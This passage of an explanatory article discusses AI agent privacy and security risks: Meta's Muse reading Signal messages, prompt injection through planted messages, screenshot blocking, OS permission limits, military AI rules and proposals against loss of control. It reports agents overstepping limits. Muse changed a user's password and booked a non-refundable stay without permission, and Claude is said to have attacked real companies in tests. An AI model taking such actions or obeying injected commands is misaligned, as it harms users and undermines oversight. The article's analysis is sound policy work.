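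This has already happened with Muse, a Meta agent launched in September 2026 and downloaded more than 10 million times. A Meta employee complained to colleagues that Muse had reminded her to answer her sister's Signal message, although she did not remember giving it access to other apps. Reuters then tried to reproduce this with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute (*Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, The Straits Times). On an Android phone, Muse took the message text from notifications. On a Mac, it used Apple's accessibility settings to find the Signal chats, take screenshots and extract the text. An iPhone blocked the same requests.

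The testers had asked Muse to read the messages, so the tests show that it could but are little evidence of how often it does so unprompted. Signal competes with Meta's WhatsApp, and Whittaker co-founded AI Now, so neither is a neutral tester. But Meta did not deny that Muse could reach the messages, and said it did so only through permissions users had granted.

Reading messages also exposes the agent to manipulation. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, so it can mistake one for the other. Attackers can exploit this by hiding commands in a web page or message, which is called prompt injection. At a Geneva conference in July 2025, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Delegated decisions, amplified risks* (2025), Whittaker gave the example of an agent booking a restaurant for a user whose friends have agreed on 9 p.m. A hacker slips in a message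 saying 8 p.m. An agent with a credit card and a family's private messages could be given a much more harmful instruction the same way. Whittaker expects prompt injection to be the first way attackers use agents against encrypted messaging apps.

### What Whittaker is asking for

Her main demand is that app makers be able to refuse AI agents access to their apps. After the Reuters tests, she asked for "consistent technical ways" to mark an app as off-limits. AI companies would have to respect the mark, and operating systems would have to enforce it. Without enforcement, an AI company could ignore the mark. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Signal Moves to Block iOS and Android AI Agents From Reading Chats*, Signal wants the refusal to cover an app's screen, files and notifications without breaking the app.

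In the meantime, Signal has improvised ways to block screenshots. Microsoft's Recall takes screenshots every few seconds and stores them in a searchable database. Microsoft gave app developers no setting to exclude their apps, so Signal used one that stops people copying films, which makes its window appear blank in any screenshot. jlund (2025) admits in *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* that this can interfere with software that reads the screen to blind people. On 20 November 2026, Signal introduced similar blocks on phones. Whittaker called them "incomplete", according to The Korea Times' *Signal restricts screenshots to block AI agents from reading messages* (2026). An agent may still be able to read data stored on the phone, and Signal has found no reliable way to block screenshots on Macs.

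Users can switch off Signal's blocks, and not all campaigners would allow that. EFF, an American digital rights group, says AI built into a device should never access encrypted conversations unless the user opts in. Fight for the Future's *AI SNITCHES* proposes letting developers block agents in a way users can't override. That would protect the brother in the Christmas example, whose words would otherwise leave the chat because of his sister's choice. It would also prevent a blind person from asking an assistant to read out a message. Fight for the Future also proposes letting any participant ban agents from a conversation, which seems fairer in a group chat.

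Whittaker also wants companies to open their agents' software to outside security researchers. Signal's developers had to reverse-engineer Android and iOS to learn how AI systems reach the data in apps, because the documentation was so poor. Even Meta's own employees didn't know that Muse could read notifications until it surprised them. Outsiders who could inspect an agent's code would probably discover this kind of access sooner.

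Her most demanding request is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program does what a written specification requires. She told the Geneva audience that some components of AI systems need it before anyone puts them into military operations or core government systems, and warned that "it's going to take a long time, it's going to be painful". AI is already making it less painful. *Entries Tagged "Signal"* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces an account of a project to verify Signal's encryption protocol. Researchers and AI models wrote the protocol's security goals as formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every one. Agents running on Google's Gemini Carbon then produced more than six million lines of proof, which a computer can check, and picked out about 1% for people to examine.

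Formal verification can prevent excessive access much better than it can prevent false answers. Engineers could in principle prove that an agent's software never opens Signal's files, but no similar proof could establish that a chatbot will be right about the cargo of a Chinese ship, because that would require a specification of which answers are true.

Whittaker says she objects to how companies are building agents, and her demands are consistent with that, since all of them would still let people use agents. She also wants governments to write security standards into their contracts, and encourages officials to ask what a system can access and whether their own security chief has examined it. A large customer such as the Pentagon could require such standards without waiting for a new law.

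### What the makers have changed

Meta says it has built protections into Muse. Each user's agent runs on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps it apart from other people's agents. BOL News' *Meta launches AI agent that can send emails, make payments* adds that a separate AI agent monitors what Muse plans to do, and that Muse sometimes asks the user before acting. Meta says it put off the launch in April to improve security. But The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s decision to pull the trigger on Meta’s AI agent* cites three people who said Zuckerberg then ordered the release despite known risks, because a start-up's agent was becoming popular. In one test, Muse had changed a user's password without permission. Meta denies that it released Muse because of pressure from the start-up.

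Meta's reply about permissions is accurate but doesn't address the complaint. Someone who lets an app see notifications may not realize that it will read their sister's messages. One employee reported that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without asking, and its terms of service make users responsible for what it does. Zuckerberg argues that companies don't need common safety standards because they already want to keep customers' trust and avoid lawsuits, but making customers responsible for Muse's mistakes weakens that argument.

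Apple has made the most useful change so far. International Business Times' *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents* describes a test version from November that splits one very broad permission in two. A Mac user can let an agent work with Mail but not with Messages, or make it ask every time. One careless click exposes much less when an agent is limited this way. However, permissions granted before the update stay valid, so anyone who has already given an agent broad access has to find the setting and change it.

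The new version also shows a reminder whenever one app is controlling another. Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026) reports that early testers complained they couldn't dismiss it. One found it "super annoying" for apps they had already approved. The limits on access will probably do more good than the reminder, because people stop noticing a warning that is always there, much as they stop checking a machine that is usually right.

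Google restricts which apps its Gemini assistant can operate on Android. Siddiqui (2026), in *Google’s hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*, found 114 apps on the list in the released software and another 20 in a test version. When Gemini orders something, it stops just before the checkout so that the user can confirm. The user can then catch a mistake, such as the wrong coat in the basket, before it costs money. In a test version early in the year, Google also warned users to supervise Gemini closely and to avoid using it for tasks involving sensitive information (Android Authority, *Gemini gets one step closer to controlling other apps*).

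The list shows that Google can admit or exclude apps one by one, which is technically close to what Signal wants, except that Google decides. Siddiqui found that Gemini could operate the Indian delivery apps Zomato and Blinkit but not their rivals Swiggy and Zepto. Google and Apple are now talking to Signal, which says it is "cautiously optimistic" about some of the operating system makers.

### "Mind the Gap" and commercial models in the military

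Whittaker's most detailed work on military AI is *Mind the Gap*, which she wrote in 2024 with Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute. It is about foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. *Mind the Gap* argues that officials worried mainly about whether these models could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that this crowded out discussion of how armed forces were already using AI to gather intelligence, watch people and select targets.

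Khlaaf and her co-authors make two arguments about commercial models in that work. The first is that companies train these models on text containing a great deal of information about real people, and nobody can reliably stop a model from using it to help identify or track someone. An adversary with access to the same model could exploit it too. The second is that a military system built on a commercial model inherits the model's weaknesses. For example, an enemy could plant misleading text on public websites, knowing that a future model may learn from it. They conclude that it may be necessary to keep both military systems and personal data apart from commercial models. They also criticise rules based on the computing power used to train a model, because such rules reflect a fear of weapons of mass destruction and can miss uses in intelligence and targeting.

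The false report about the Chinese ship came from ordinary intelligence work, which seems to support their choice of subject. Their two arguments fit the case less well, since nobody has reported that an enemy tampered with the chatbot or that personal data played any part. Their remedy, applied strictly, would still have prevented the report, because the analyst would have had no such chatbot to ask. A former official said the Pentagon's internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones. If so, the remedy would have had to cover those too.

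But a model built only for the military could also be wrong, and analysts might trust it more because it was their own. The Air Force's overconfident targeting AI was designed for military use from the start. Keeping military models separate therefore protects better against sabotage and leaks than against unchecked answers, and it would not have corrected the old database entry for the school in Minab.

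### Which rules would have covered the analyst's question?

Most of the rules governments have written or promised for military AI cover weapons. The Pentagon's main one is Directive 3000.09, which it reissued in January 2023. The directive requires weapon systems with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A chatbot that interprets a cargo list is not a weapon system, so the analyst's question fell outside the directive. The strike on Minab probably complied with it, because people approved the target.

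The next international rules may have the same gap. At a UN conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026, governments agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons after 13 years of discussion. According to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, in The Science Diplomat, experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States wanted a slower process leading to a non-binding agreement. If the text covers only weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, it won't apply to intelligence reports.

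The statements made after President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen that month are broader but vaguer. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement contained this agreement. Boarding a ship would presumably count as a military decision, but humans were involved throughout the ship episode, so the agreement would not have prevented it.

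An earlier, less ambitious step might have been more useful. Axios reported that after a summit in September, the United States announced a channel for the two governments to discuss AI incidents. If a boarding had gone ahead, a quick explanation through this channel might have prevented fighting. But the Americans would first have had to know that AI was behind the report, which they learned only when someone examined it closely.

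The 2015 version of Intelligence Community Directive 203 is not specific to AI, but it comes closest of any rule to covering the analyst's question. It requires American intelligence analysts to describe the quality of their sources and explain their uncertainty. A chatbot's claim about nuclear components, with no traceable evidence behind it, would fail that standard. It is unclear whether the directive applied to an analyst at a special operations headquarters, or whether anyone there enforced it.

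A short rule for such cases could require a report to disclose that AI helped produce it and to link each important claim to the original intelligence. Before an armed operation, a second analyst would have to check these claims independently. Analysts could skip the second check for routine summaries, where mistakes do little harm.

The Pentagon could probably have done a basic check of the 1,000 targets that American forces hit on the first day in Iran, despite the usual objection that checking takes too long in a war. If checking one target against recent satellite images took fifteen minutes, checking them all would take 250 hours, or one eight-hour day for about 31 people. The Pentagon's programme for protecting civilians once had around 200. Difficult targets would take much longer, and a specialist would have to know which images to request.

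### What people who fear loss of control want

Amodei set out his proposals in November, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wants a law that would make the leading AI companies assess their models' risks, submit the models to outside testing and let evaluators work inside the companies. The government could block a training run that looked too dangerous. He opposes a general pause, but proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. During that time, people could look for faults in the new model before it could pass them on.

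The White House has preferred voluntary promises. Reuters reported on 3 December in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. These promises carry out the Accord on Super Intelligence that companies signed with Trump in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors should be hired a month before they have common standards to audit against.

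Neither plan would have applied to the analyst, because both regulate the companies that make AI and the mistake happened at a customer. An outside tester might have found that the model was bad at judging cargo, but could not have made anyone at the Pentagon read the result. The plans would do more to reduce carelessness inside the companies. For example, a competent auditor might well have asked how Anthropic knew its hacking tests were offline.

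| Measure | Against careless use | Against loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting what a system can access | Yes, because an error or leak does less damage | Yes, as long as the system can't get round the limits |
| Tracing AI claims to the original evidence | Yes | Very little |
| Formal verification of the surrounding software | For access, but not for the truth of answers | For access, but not for what the model pursues |
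| Reporting incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Outside testing of models | Partly, because users may still ignore known faults | Yes, unless the model behaves differently in tests |
| Human approval of military action | Only if the person has time and evidence | Partly |
| Waiting before a new model helps build the next | No | Yes |

Incident reporting and limits on what AI systems can access are the measures that Whittaker and Amodei could most easily support together. They don't have to agree on how likely a takeover is, because a system without access to a bank account can't empty it by mistake or on purpose. Incident reporting is currently weak. The public learned of the Chinese ship only from unnamed sources, and Anthropic was slow to tell the Philadelphia police about Claude's false tip.

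### Where the remedies conflict

Watching an AI system closely can conflict with privacy. Anthropic discovered Claude's attacks on real companies only by searching its test records. Records of what agents do for ordinary users would help find similar behaviour outside tests, but they would also contain users' messages and purchases. Meta plans an encrypted version of Muse, which might keep Meta from reading what people tell their agent but could also make it harder for the company to notice the agent doing something harmful. Whittaker would rather give agents less access, so that there is less to record. This works for an app that keeps agents out altogether, but not for someone who wants an agent to do their shopping.

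Limiting agents, as Whittaker wants, can also strengthen the companies whose power she objects to. The European Union's Digital Markets Act makes the largest technology companies open their platforms to competitors. Apple (2026) says that regulators' interpretation of the law would force it to give any company's assistant direct access to private data and control over other apps, so it has kept its new Siri AI off iPhones in the EU. Whittaker fears the same kind of access. But Apple has a commercial reason to keep rival assistants out, and if it did, its own assistant would still be on the phone.

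Apple says in *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* that data Siri sends to its special servers is not stored or accessible to the company. Signal objects that the AI provider still decides how much privacy people get with such technology. Whittaker wants Signal to be able to refuse all AI assistants, including Apple's. She would still depend on Apple, Google and Microsoft to enforce the refusal, so regulators might have to make them apply it to their own products.

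Developers could abuse the right to refuse agents. Whittaker noted in Geneva that Spotify does not want other companies to have all its data about listeners, which is as much a business interest as a privacy concern. Meta could shut all agents except Muse out of WhatsApp and say it was protecting users. A rule that an app must refuse either all agents, including its owner's, or none would make this harder.

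Amodei's plan has a similar problem from Whittaker's point of view. In Geneva she warned about "a handful of organizations" building AI into economies and governments. His law would put those organisations under supervision, but they would still build the most powerful systems. Her demand for openness need not conflict with his concern for security. A company could keep its underlying model secret and still let outside researchers inspect the software that controls what an agent may read or buy. This would make agents easier to check but do little about the concentration of power.
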